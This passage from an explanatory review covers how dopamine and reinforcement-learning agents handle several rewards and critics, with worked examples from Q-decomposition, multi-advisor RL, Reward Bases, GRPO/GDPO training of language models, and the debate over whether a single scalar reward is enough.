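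The individual dopamine neurons varied in what they responded to, but a pattern of activity across them matched the RPE. Suppose, for example, that one neuron's activity equals the RPE plus a novelty signal, and another's equals the RPE minus the same signal. Neither neuron carries a pure RPE, but their average does. An experimenter who studied them one at a time could conclude that the fly has no RPE.

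In the conditioning tasks, the model's dopamine neurons developed varied signals even though the network was trained to match a single number, how strongly the fly should approach or avoid an odour. An RPE is so useful for such tasks that a trained network might be expected to find something like it, and this result does not prove that real flies have one. It does show that a mixed population of dopamine neurons can support orderly learning without anyone dividing up the error beforehand.

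### Artificial agents that learn from local errors

Most AI systems based on neural networks learn from a single error. An algorithm called backpropagation starts with the error at the network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each connection contributed. Dopamine spreads too widely to give each synapse its own error signal in this way.

In *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals*, Guan, Verch and colleagues (2024) built an agent called Artificial Dopamine to test whether cruder signals would be enough for learning. Each layer of its network predicts the value of every action, calculates its own temporal-difference error and adjusts only its own weights, and no error passes between layers. If two layers predict 0.6 and 0.9 for an action that earns a final reward of 1, their errors are +0.4 and +0.1. To choose an action, the agent averages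 the layers' predictions, which gives 0.75 in this example.

The layers still influence one another through their activity. Each sends its output to the layer above and, one time step later, to the layer below. A lower layer can therefore use what a higher one has detected, but it never receives the size of the higher layer's error.

Guan and colleagues tested the agent on 14 tasks, including simplified Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. It often did about as well as standard agents that use backpropagation. The researchers chose some parts of the network because they worked, without claiming that the brain has anything similar, so the result is not evidence about how dopamine works in animals. But it counters the objection that a brain could not learn anything complicated from separate local errors. Every layer received the same reward, and the errors differed only because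 the layers made different predictions.

### When different signals imply different rewards

Since one reward can generate many errors, varied dopamine signals do not by themselves show that a brain has several objectives. Although the partial errors described by Liebana and colleagues change what an animal learns, each is computed by comparing a prediction with the same drop of water.

Stronger evidence would be an outcome that counts as a reward in one error signal but not in another, even after accounting for what each part of the brain had predicted. The songbirds that returned to a noisy perch but changed their song to avoid the same noise come close to providing it. The threat signal in the tail of the striatum is another candidate. Responses to neutral events are a separate problem for these models, in which such events produce no RPE to divide.

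Researchers could test a candidate by changing the value of a single outcome. If a mouse drinks until it is no longer thirsty, water should lose most of its value, and every error computed from water should shrink, whichever features or statistics the neurons use. A threat signal with its own reward should respond to a monster about as strongly as before. The researchers would have to check that the mouse was still alert and moving normally, because drowsiness alone could weaken both signals.

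## Agents and brain models with several rewards and critics, 2003–2026

An agent with separate rewards for food and water has two objectives, and it needs a way to choose one action based on both. Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades, usually to make learning easier rather than to imitate animals. Their results show which problems a brain with several rewards would have to solve.

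### One value function for each reward

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) divided an agent into subagents, each with its own share of the reward. A subagent learns how much of its own reward to expect after each possible action. The agent adds up these values and takes the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the subagents' values. In other designs, subagents only recommend actions, which loses useful information. Suppose an animal can go to a bush worth 10 in food, a spring worth 10 in water, or a riverbank worth 8 in each. The food subagent would recommend the bush and the water subagent the spring, so neither would recommend the riverbank. Adding the two subagents' values gives 10 for the bush, 10 for the spring and 16 for the riverbank,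 so the animal would choose the riverbank.

A subagent may also need less information about the world than the whole agent does, which makes its values easier to learn. In this design, each subagent has its own reward, values and errors, and the subagents share only the final choice.

In 2011 Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced Horde, a design with far more value functions. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes Horde as many small learners, called demons, that learn in parallel from the same experience. Each demon predicts the future total of a pseudo-reward, which can be any useful signal computed from what the agent observes. On a robot, for example, one demon could predict how much light a sensor will pick up, and another how soon the robot would hit a wall if it drove straight ahead.

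The robot may not be driving straight ahead while the second demon learns, so the demon has to learn off-policy, meaning that it learns about one way of behaving from experience of another. Horde was meant to build general knowledge. The robot does not have to seek any of the pseudo-rewards, so an agent can have thousands of values and errors without thousands of goals.

Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues at DeepMind developed in 2017, make it easy to turn such predictions into choices. As with the successor representation, the agent calculates a policy's value by multiplying the prediction for each feature by that feature's value and adding the results.

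Suppose an agent has learned two policies. From its current position, the first would bring 5 units of food and 1 of water, and the second 1 of food and 4 of water. If each unit of food is worth 1 and each unit of water 2, the policies are worth 5 + 2 = 7 and 1 + 8 = 9. The agent can follow the second policy immediately, even if it has never experienced these values for food and water. If its predictions are accurate, repeating this comparison at every step guarantees that it does at least as well as sticking to either policy.

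Van Seijen and colleagues used separate value functions to make a single difficult task easier. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture splits an ordinary reward into parts, learns a value function for each part, and adds the values to choose an action. They tested it on Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each pellet, ghost and fruit had its own reward. The whole game has about 10⁷⁷ possible states, but predicting whether Ms. Pac-Man will reach a particular spot involves only about 1,000 states.

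The agent scored 25,304 points from the usual starting position, compared with 15,693 for a human player. A standard agent called A3C scored 2,423 with similarly processed images and more than five times as much training. The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers also specified what each object was worth and how to divide the task.

Adding up the values caused a problem. With a weight of −1,000 on each ghost, the agent improved for a while and then got worse. As it learned more about the ghosts, their combined values came to outweigh those of the last few pellets, and it struggled to finish levels. The researchers solved this by rescaling the point-scoring values to lie between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost weight to −10. Although the agent learned about safety and points separately, the researchers still had to decide how much safety should count relative to points.

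### How separate critics can make an agent wait forever

A more basic problem can arise even when the weights are right. Suppose an agent stands between food and water, each worth 10. It can eat, drink or wait for one step, and the episode ends when it eats or drinks. The agent has a food critic and a water critic, both trained by Q-learning with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

The food critic values eating at 10 and drinking at 0. It values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is correct only if the agent eats at the next step. The water critic values drinking at 10 and eating at 0. It also values waiting at 9, which is correct only if the agent drinks at the next step. The total value is therefore 10 for eating, 10 for drinking and 18 for waiting, so the agent waits. The values are the same at every later step, so it waits forever and never receives a reward.

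Each critic's estimate would be correct if its goal were the agent's only goal. But the total for waiting includes both the food and the water, and the agent can have only one.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of state an attractor. If the two rewards are r₁ and r₂, the agent waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than both r₁ and r₂. For equal rewards, this happens at any γ above 0.5. They compare the situation to Buridan's ass, the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot choose, but the agent can also get stuck when the rewards are unequal. With γ = 0.9, if food is worth 12 and water 10, eating has a value of 12 and waiting 0.9 × 22 = 19.8. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because waiting has the highest value.

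An agent can also get stuck when it has no explicit option to wait. In another of their examples, an agent stands next to a wall, and three fruits are each two moves away in different directions. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent away from the other two. With a reward of 1 for each fruit, moving towards any one of them has a total value of γ + 2γ³, while bumping into the wall has a value of 3γ². At γ = 0.9, these are about 2.36 and 2.43, so the agent keeps bumping into the wall.

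Laroche and colleagues saw the same behavior in Pac-Boy, a simplified maze game with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts. Each possible fruit had its own critic. At γ = 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. At γ = 0.4, it played almost perfectly, since going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this game. But a low γ also gives distant rewards little weight, and when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the critics could no longer reliably detect distant fruit.

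### Evaluating the policy the agent follows

The cure is for every critic to evaluate the policy that the agent actually follows. The difference lies in how each critic computes its error:

Q-learning: δᵢ = rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(next, any action) − Qᵢ(now, action taken)

Sarsa: δᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ(next, next action taken) − Qᵢ(now, action taken)

In Q-learning, each critic uses whichever next action is best for its own reward, so different critics can use different actions. In Sarsa, they all use the action that the agent takes next, so their errors add up to the error that a single critic would compute from the whole reward. Russell and Zimdars report that subagents reach the best overall policy with Sarsa but not with Q-learning.

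Laroche and colleagues proposed a similar method in which each critic uses the action with the highest total value at the next step. They also tested the option of having critics assume that the agent will act at random. In the food and water example, the three assumptions lead to these totals:

| What each critic assumes the agent will do next | Eat | Drink | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue that critic's own goal | 10 | 10 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
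| Choose at random | 10 | 10 | 4.3 + 4.3 = 8.6 |
| Eat, as the agent in fact will | 10 | 10 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

Both alternatives stop the agent from waiting, but assuming random actions makes it too cautious. It would avoid crossing a bridge, for instance, because an agent moving at random would probably fall off. In Pac-Boy, this agent avoided distant ghosts so strongly that it often failed to collect the last fruits.

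Using the agent's real choices leads to the best overall policy if every critic can observe the full state. This requirement removes some of the benefit of dividing the task. A food critic without information about water, for example, cannot predict when the agent will drink. Laroche and colleagues could not guarantee that learning would converge when critics observed only part of the state, although it always did in their experiments. In Pac-Boy, the method was nearly as good as Q-learning with γ = 0.4 and handled noise much better.

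### Values that change with hunger and thirst

An animal has a further reason to keep its values separate, because the worth of food and water changes over the day. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns one value function for each type of reward and weights it by the animal's current need. If mᵢ is the need for reward i, the model is:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

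V(now) = m₁V₁(now) + m₂V₂(now) + …

The first equation is the ordinary TD error, computed separately for each reward. The second gives the total value that guides the animal's choice. If the needs never changed, this total would equal the value learned by an ordinary TD agent.

Suppose an animal has learned how much food and water to expect on two paths. Becoming thirsty can reverse its choice without any new learning:

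| | Left path | Right path |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value for food | 4 | 1 |
| Learned value for water | 1 | 3 |
| Total when hungry (food × 1, water × 0.5) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total when thirsty (food × 0.5, water × 2) | 4 | 6.5 |

An agent that had stored only the totals from when it was hungry would keep going left until it had learned them again.

Rats can make this kind of change immediately. In an experiment that Millidge and colleagues describe, rats learned that one lever signalled a sugary drink and another an extremely salty one. The researchers then put the rats into a state that mimicked a severe lack of salt, which they had never experienced. The rats went straight to the salt lever, before tasting the solution again. A separate prediction for salt would explain this, because only its weight would need to change.

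Dopamine signals can also adjust without new learning. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core of rats that had learned that a cue predicted food. After the rats had eaten until they were full, the cue released less dopamine, even though the researchers had not paired it with food again. This happened whether the rats had eaten the predicted food or a different one.

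These results fit Reward Bases, but an animal could also produce them by planning ahead or using a successor representation. Millidge and colleagues argue that their model is simpler. For 1,000 states, a full successor representation would need a table of 1,000 × 1,000 predictions, while Reward Bases would need only 2,000 values for food and water. They also point out that fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their needs with the help of dopamine neurons.

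The basic model learns about food equally well whether the animal is hungry or full, but real animals don't always do so. In one experiment, researchers trained animals to associate a cue with food while the animals were full. In later tests, the animals' dopamine neurons responded to the food but not to the cue, as if the animals had learned nothing. Millidge and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying each error by the current need, which speeds up learning about food when the animal is hungry. But an animal would then learn little about water until it was thirsty, even though that knowledge might be useful later.

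### Nineteen neurons in one monkey

If the brain works like this, some dopamine neurons should respond more to errors about food and others more to errors about drink. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published experiment that had recorded individual dopamine neurons while cues predicted these different types of reward. In that experiment, Armin Lak and colleagues showed a monkey five pictures that predicted various amounts of juice or banana, and recorded 19 dopamine neurons. They concluded that the neurons encoded how much the monkey valued each reward.

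The reanalysis found that value affected all 19 neurons, but in seven of them the strength of this effect depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. In 1,000 random shuffles of the reward types, the researchers never found as many as seven such neurons. The monkey's two favourite rewards were the largest amounts of juice and banana, so a shared error signal should have made the neurons respond similarly to both, but a neuron's response to one barely predicted its response to the other. One neuron fired below its baseline after the picture for the large piece of banana.

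Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the two errors. Millidge and colleagues showed in a simulation that a network could still learn the correct values from such mixtures, even when dopamine neurons were connected to the striatum at random. The brain would therefore not need a perfectly separate circuit for each reward.

The evidence is limited because all the data came from 19 neurons in one monkey, and Millidge and colleagues call their test preliminary. Each reward also had its own picture, so a neuron might have responded to particular images rather than to the rewards. A statistical model based on the pictures alone fit the data less well, but five pictures are too few to rule this out completely.

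A reliable difference between juice-related and banana-related errors could arise even if the brain had only one reward. In the feature-specific model of Lee, Daw and colleagues, one neuron might receive information mainly about the juice pictures and another mainly about the banana pictures, and each would compute its share of a single error. A better test would be to let the monkey drink its fill of juice while it was still hungry, and see whether the juice-related errors shrank much more than the banana-related ones.

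### Dopamine pathways for particular rewards

Evidence for specialised dopamine neurons is stronger in insects. Millidge and colleagues cite experiments in which different dopamine neurons in flies responded to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events. They also cite a recent experiment in mammals in which some dopamine neurons responded mainly to food and others mainly to water.

A study published in November 2026 by researchers including Zachary Knight of the University of California, San Francisco, found a specialised pathway that links a food's flavour to the nutrients that follow. An animal tastes food at once, but its gut takes time to register what the food contains. According to The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026), signals from the gut lead to dopamine release in the left basolateral amygdala in the minute after eating.

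This pathway lies outside the usual dopamine targets, and its timing is very different from that of the brief burst that follows a drop of juice. An experiment that recorded only the striatum, or only the first few seconds after eating, would miss it. Bouchard and colleagues recorded dopamine in the basolateral amygdala, but their mice received water, which contains no nutrients.

The nutrient pathway is good evidence that the brain has a separate teaching signal for one kind of benefit, but it is less clear that the brain treats nutrients as a separate objective. The amygdala might store a separate value for nutrients, which hunger could raise or lower, or it might help add a delayed part of the reward to the food's overall value.

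### One network for each need

Keeping needs separate might also help an animal to learn. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared an agent with a separate network for each need to an agent with one network for all of them. Both agents moved around a small grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. Each agent had four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or body water, which fell slowly unless it found the right resource. The levels started at 0.5, and the agent had to raise all of them close to 5 and keep them there.

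The modular agent had four networks, and the other agent had one larger network. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable connections in total. All the networks received the same information and used Q-learning. The single network learned from one reward, based on how much closer the four levels had come to their targets overall. Each of the four networks learned only from changes in its own level, and the modular agent added up the values they gave each action to choose what to do.

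The agents had 30,000 steps to learn. The single-network agent did best when it began with a long period of mostly random actions. The modular agent needed almost no such period, and without it did at least as well as the best single-network agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one need also leads the agent to explore in ways that serve its other needs. When thirst leads the agent to a new place, the food network also learns about that place.

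In a second test, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20 halfway through training, a value neither agent had seen. The single-network agent then had trouble controlling the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. This makes sense because an unfamiliar input about one need, such as water, can disrupt everything a shared network has learned, whereas the modular agent still had separate networks for the other needs.

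The same group extended the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Across a range of simulated environments, modular agents again explored without added randomness and coped better when the environment changed. They also still controlled their internal levels well as the number of needs grew.

It is harder to tell how much of the advantage in the 2022 comparison came from modularity, partly because the two agents had slightly different objectives. If dᵢ is the distance of level i from its target, the single network was trained to reduce √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴), while the separate networks together were trained to reduce d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄². Suppose two levels are 4 and 3 below their targets and the other two are on target. For the single network, raising the lower level by 1 brings about three times as much reward as raising the higher one by 1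 (5.6 against 1.9). For the separate networks, the rewards are 7 for the lower level and 5 for the higher one. The single network was therefore rewarded less for meeting smaller needs while a large one remained.

The modular agent also added up Q-learning values, which can make an agent wait forever. The researchers used γ = 0.5 for both agents because it worked best for the single network. At this setting, two equal goals would not quite be enough to cause waiting. The 2022 results therefore don't show that the design would work in a task that requires planning far ahead.

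### A penalty for departing from a default policy

In *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2025) argue that neither kind of critic is good enough for an animal with changing needs. Q-learning critics can rank the options wrongly even when the agent never gets stuck. In their example, an agent values two juices equally and has to go left or right. The combined values from Q-learning are 5 for each direction, but the most the agent can get is 3.5 on the left and 4.5 on the right.

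The following amounts would produce those numbers. After going left, the agent can choose 7 units of juice 1 or 3 of juice 2. After going right, it can choose 1 unit of juice 1 or 9 of juice 2. Each juice has a weight of 0.5. The two critics predict 7 and 3 on the left and 1 and 9 on the right, so the weighted total is (7 + 3)/2 = (1 + 9)/2 = 5 on both sides. But the agent can choose only one juice, so the best outcome is 7/2 = 3.5 on the left and 9/2 = 4.5 on the right.

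Critics that evaluate the policy the agent follows avoid this mistake, but their values can mislead when the agent's needs change. Suppose a corridor leads to a fork, with juice 1 on the left and juice 2 on the right. While the agent wants only juice 2, it always turns right, and the juice 1 critic learns to predict no juice 1 from the corridor. If the agent then needs juice 1, it has little reason to enter the corridor, even though it once knew the way. Reward Bases has the same weakness because its values depend on the animal's recent behavior.

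Mahajan and Seymour propose that the dopamine system maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a default policy. At each step, the agent in effect receives:

r − τ × KL

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from the default policy's, and τ sets the size of the penalty. If the default policy is to go left or right with equal probability, KL is 0 for an agent that does the same, about 0.37 for one that goes left 90 per cent of the time, and about 0.69 for one that always goes left.

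Because of the penalty, it is no longer best to take the highest-valued action every time. Each critic therefore replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a "soft" maximum, which also gives some weight to the other actions:

V = τ log Σ π_d(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)

Here π_d(a) is the probability of action a under the default policy. The critics can learn off-policy, so a change in the agent's needs doesn't corrupt their values. The agent then combines the critics' values in a similar way, with a weight wᵢ for each reward:

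Q = τ log Σ wᵢ exp(Qᵢ/τ)

In the class of problems they consider, this total is exactly what a single critic would learn if the same formula combined the rewards. This holds because the exponentials of the values obey a linear equation, so adding the solutions for the separate rewards gives a solution for the combined reward. In the juice example with τ = 1 and a random default policy, the combined values are about 5.6 for left and 7.6 for right, so the agent correctly prefers right.

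In a simulated building with four rooms and three goals, the researchers changed which goal mattered every 1,000 episodes. Their agent collected more reward than the others they tested. An agent with a successor representation had the most trouble returning to an earlier goal, because its predictions depended on the route it had taken recently.

The exact result requires a combined reward that is not an ordinary sum. With τ = 1 and equal weights, 5 units of each juice have a combined reward of 5, while 9 units of one and 1 of the other have a combined reward of about 8.3. An ordinary average would be 5 in both cases. The formula therefore favours doing very well on one goal over doing fairly well on both, which seems a poor rule for an animal that needs both food and water. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that the formula can fit human choices badly when people try to maximise a weighted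 sum. Their method also works with summed rewards, but only approximately.

They use the same theory to explain the mixed signals in the tail of the striatum. If the default policy slowly follows the animal's own habits, the penalty shrinks as an action becomes habitual, much as an action prediction error (APE) does. For threats, the model gives a new object both a neutral value and a negative one, and weights them by the animal's estimate of how likely it is to be in danger. Simulated animals then repeatedly approached the object and retreated, as mice do, even though they were never punished.

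Greenstreet and colleagues found that mice were more likely to repeat a choice after a larger signal in the tail of the striatum. This is hard to reconcile with treating the APE as a penalty, because a larger penalty should make an action less attractive. The same signal might also update the default policy, which would encourage repetition, but the model would then need one signal to have two opposite effects.

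The model predicts how critics will learn when an animal's needs keep switching in a task with at least two steps. Critics that evaluate the policy the animal actually follows should partly unlearn the value of whichever reward it is ignoring, but off-policy critics should not. Most experiments with several rewards have had only one step, where both kinds of critic learn in the same way.

### Language models trained on several rewards

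Developers of language models also have to combine rewards. The policy here is the model's way of choosing each next piece of text, and the reward usually comes from automatic checks or from another model that grades the answer. Developers may want an answer to be correct, safe, clear and not too long, and they often add up the scores for these qualities before the model learns from them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used several rewards to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for presenting its reasoning in the required format. An earlier version had mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. The company reported that this reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance.

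DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't use a critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. For each answer, the algorithm subtracts the group's average total reward from the answer's own total, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Training makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

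Adding up the rewards before comparing answers can hide differences that matter. In January 2026, researchers at NVIDIA proposed a variant called GDPO, which compares answers on each reward separately and then adds up the results. They reported that it worked better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. The table shows how the two methods differ for groups of two answers. Each answer gets a reward of 0 or 1 for being correct and another for having the right format. The table omits GDPO's final rescaling step.

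| First answer (correct, format) | Second answer (correct, format) | Signals from the summed reward | Signals from separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With the summed reward, the second answer gets the same signal whether it succeeds in one respect or both. Comparing the answers separately in each respect fixes this, but it doesn't help in the last row, where one answer is correct but badly formatted and the other is wrong but well formatted. The model learns nothing from this pair because the developer gave correctness and format equal weight.

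Summing the rewards during training also fixes their relative importance. A user who later wants shorter answers can ask for them, but cannot increase a stored value for brevity the way thirst increases the value of water in Reward Bases. *Rewarded Soups*, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023, is more flexible. It trains a copy of the model on each reward, then averages the copies' parameters in the proportions the user prefers.

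A sum also lets a gain on one reward make up for a loss on another. If helpfulness and safety each range from 0 to 1, an answer that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety has the same total as one that scores 0.6 for both. A developer who considers any safety score below 0.5 unacceptable could give such answers no credit for helpfulness. The first answer would then score 0.2 and the second 1.2. The model would still learn from a single number, but it could no longer make up for an unsafe answer by being more helpful.

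## The dispute over whether one reward number is enough, 2021–2026

A developer who adds up scores for correctness, safety and brevity assumes that the total can represent everything the developer wants. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, stated in 2004, is far more general. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives, where "expected" means averaged over chance outcomes.

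People arguing about the hypothesis often mix up three claims: that a scalar reward can express any goal, that an agent can learn well from such a reward, and that people can specify the right one. A reward of 1 for curing a disease and 0 otherwise expresses a goal clearly. But an agent learning by trial and error might never receive the 1, and the reward includes no penalty for harm that patients could suffer along the way.

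### Intelligence from a single reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a further hypothesis, that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities we call intelligence can all be understood as helping an agent maximise reward. Sutton was one of its four authors, all employees of DeepMind. A squirrel trying to minimise its hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. In a world this complicated, the choice of reward might hardly matter. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects may have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent new tools or found a pebble-collecting company.

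Their main example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the end of the game. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned them together because they all helped it win. But Go has an exact score that nobody disputes, so AlphaZero's success is weak evidence that one reward number would work for goals that people find hard to put into numbers.

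Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may have to balance several objectives, but they write that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as attitudes to risk. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case that a general solution would cover.

### The case for several rewards

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a scalar reward is a special case of a vector reward, with only one element. A method that handles any number of rewards therefore also handles a single reward, but the reverse isn't true. They agree that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, including imitation and basic language, but doubt that it could explain more sophisticated uses of language, such as persuading someone without losing their trust.

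Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but animals seek food, water, sex and company without necessarily having reproduction as a goal. Because pain calls for an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days, they conclude that no single reward signal could combine the two. They add that dopamine seems to carry a prediction error rather than a reward, so even a single dopamine signal would not mean that the animal has a single objective. They accept that the brain may compare options in something like a common currency, but the relative values of those options change as the animal becomes hungry or thirsty.

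The point about dopamine is sound, but changing exchange rates do not rule out a scalar reward. If hunger and thirst are part of the animal's state, a single formula can give more reward for water when the animal is thirsty. Dulberg and colleagues tested a single-network agent with this kind of reward, computed from four internal levels. The same formula could penalize a second of pain more than an hour of mild hunger. The biological evidence therefore better supports the claim that separate rewards are useful for learning than the claim that a scalar could not express what the animal needs.

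### A compromise that no weighted sum selects

Weighted sums do have a real limitation, which three policies are enough to show. Suppose that each policy always earns the same amounts on two objectives:

| Policy | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Worse of the two objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
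| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose policy A scores 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.4 on both. If the objectives are added with weights w and 1 − w, A totals w, B totals 1 − w and C totals 0.4. At least one of the weights must be 0.5 or more, so C never comes first. The maximin rule, which picks the policy with the highest minimum score across the objectives, chooses C.

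One objection is that the agent could toss a coin between A and B. On average it would earn (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both objectives, so there is no reason to choose C if only averages matter. But a weighted sum still gives the agent no reason to toss the coin. With equal weights, A, B and the coin toss all score 0.5, and with any other weights either A or B scores higher. Under maximin applied to the averages, the agent would prefer the coin toss, which scores 0.5, to A and B, which both score 0.

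Whether a coin toss is good enough depends on what the objectives are. If they are the health of two patients, each patient can expect 0.5, but one will always end up with 0. A doctor who cares about how the worse-off patient actually fares should take the lower score in each possible result and average these scores. The coin toss then scores 0 and C scores 0.4. A scalar reward can express this version of the rule by giving the agent the smaller of its two totals at the end, but calculating that reward requires keeping track of what happened earlier.

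### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Most reinforcement-learning agents receive a Markov reward, which depends only on their latest experience, usually the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that Markov rewards suit the standard algorithms for planning and learning, which is part of their appeal.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks a designer could convey to a learning agent through a Markov reward. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of events. They proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the agent's state is only its position. Going left everywhere and going up everywhere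 are both acceptable, but no reward for individual steps can make both policies better than every policy that goes left in some positions and up in others.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose Bob presses a red or a green button in one room, then does the same in a second room. Alice wants him to use both colours, in either order. Ignoring discounting, let red earn a reward of a and green a reward of b in the first room, and let red earn c and green d in the second.

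| Policy | Acceptable to Alice | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then green | Yes | a + d |
| Green, then red | Yes | b + c |
| Red, then red | No | a + c |
| Green, then green | No | b + d |

If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible total, M, then the four rewards a, b, c and d add up to 2M. The totals for the two unacceptable policies also add up to 2M, and neither can be more than M, so each must be exactly M. Bob would then have no reason to avoid those policies. If his state in the second room included the colour he had already pressed, Alice could reward him for pressing the other one.

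Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Under almost all the conditions they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets may not resemble the goals people have, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem would arise in practice. The researchers also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known environment, if such a reward exists.

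### Five conditions for a single reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles in which chance decides which history happens. They proved that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from one event to another, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, in which a rational person maximises the average of a number called utility.

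| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent | Finding justice and mercy impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate, and chocolate to apples |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, with the same probability, doesn't change which you prefer | Being indifferent between treating either of two patients but preferring to toss a coin |
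| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of a disaster, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the strength of your preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Wanting green after red but red after green |

If u is utility and t is the event that comes first, the fifth axiom means that:

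u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The factor γ(t) can weaken or remove a preference but not reverse it. Alice's preference between the buttons in the second room reverses depending on which button Bob pressed in the first, so no Markov reward can express it.

The first four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history. After each event, the agent receives the change in the utility of everything that has happened so far:

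reward = u(history including the new event) − u(history before it)

Suppose an agent's utility is the smaller of its totals for food and water. If it gets a unit of food first, the reward is 0 because it still has no water. A unit of water then raises the smaller total to 1, so the reward is 1. If the water had come first, the food would have brought the reward instead. The agent needs to remember only these two totals to compute its reward, but some goals would require it to remember everything, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute the reward for such a goal.

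History-dependent rewards still cannot express maximin when the rule applies to averages. Maximin can prefer a coin toss between A and B to either option, but the toss's expected reward always lies halfway between those of A and B, so it can't be higher than both. Goals that set a limit on an average have the same problem. Suppose a delivery company wants to maximize profit while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above. Route A has a profit of 1 and a safety score of 0, and route B has a profit of 5 and a safety score of −1. The company prefers A because B's safety score is too low. But if it spends half its days on a very safe route with no profit and a safety score of +1, using B on the other days brings an average profit of 2.5 and an average safety score of 0. Using A instead would bring an average profit of only 0.5, so the company now prefers B. Its preference between A and B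 has reversed because both were mixed with the same third route, which violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues present their theorem as neither a confirmation nor a refutation of the reward hypothesis, because people can disagree about whether a goal that breaks an axiom is sensible. For example, a doctor who tosses a coin to choose between two patients doesn't seem irrational. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that being treated after a fair toss is a different history from being treated because the doctor chose you, and could add a reward for fairness. This works, but it makes the reward depend on how the doctor decides as well as on who gets better. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the hypothesis as settled on Bowling and colleagues' terms, but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed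 process from the one the hypothesis was meant to describe.

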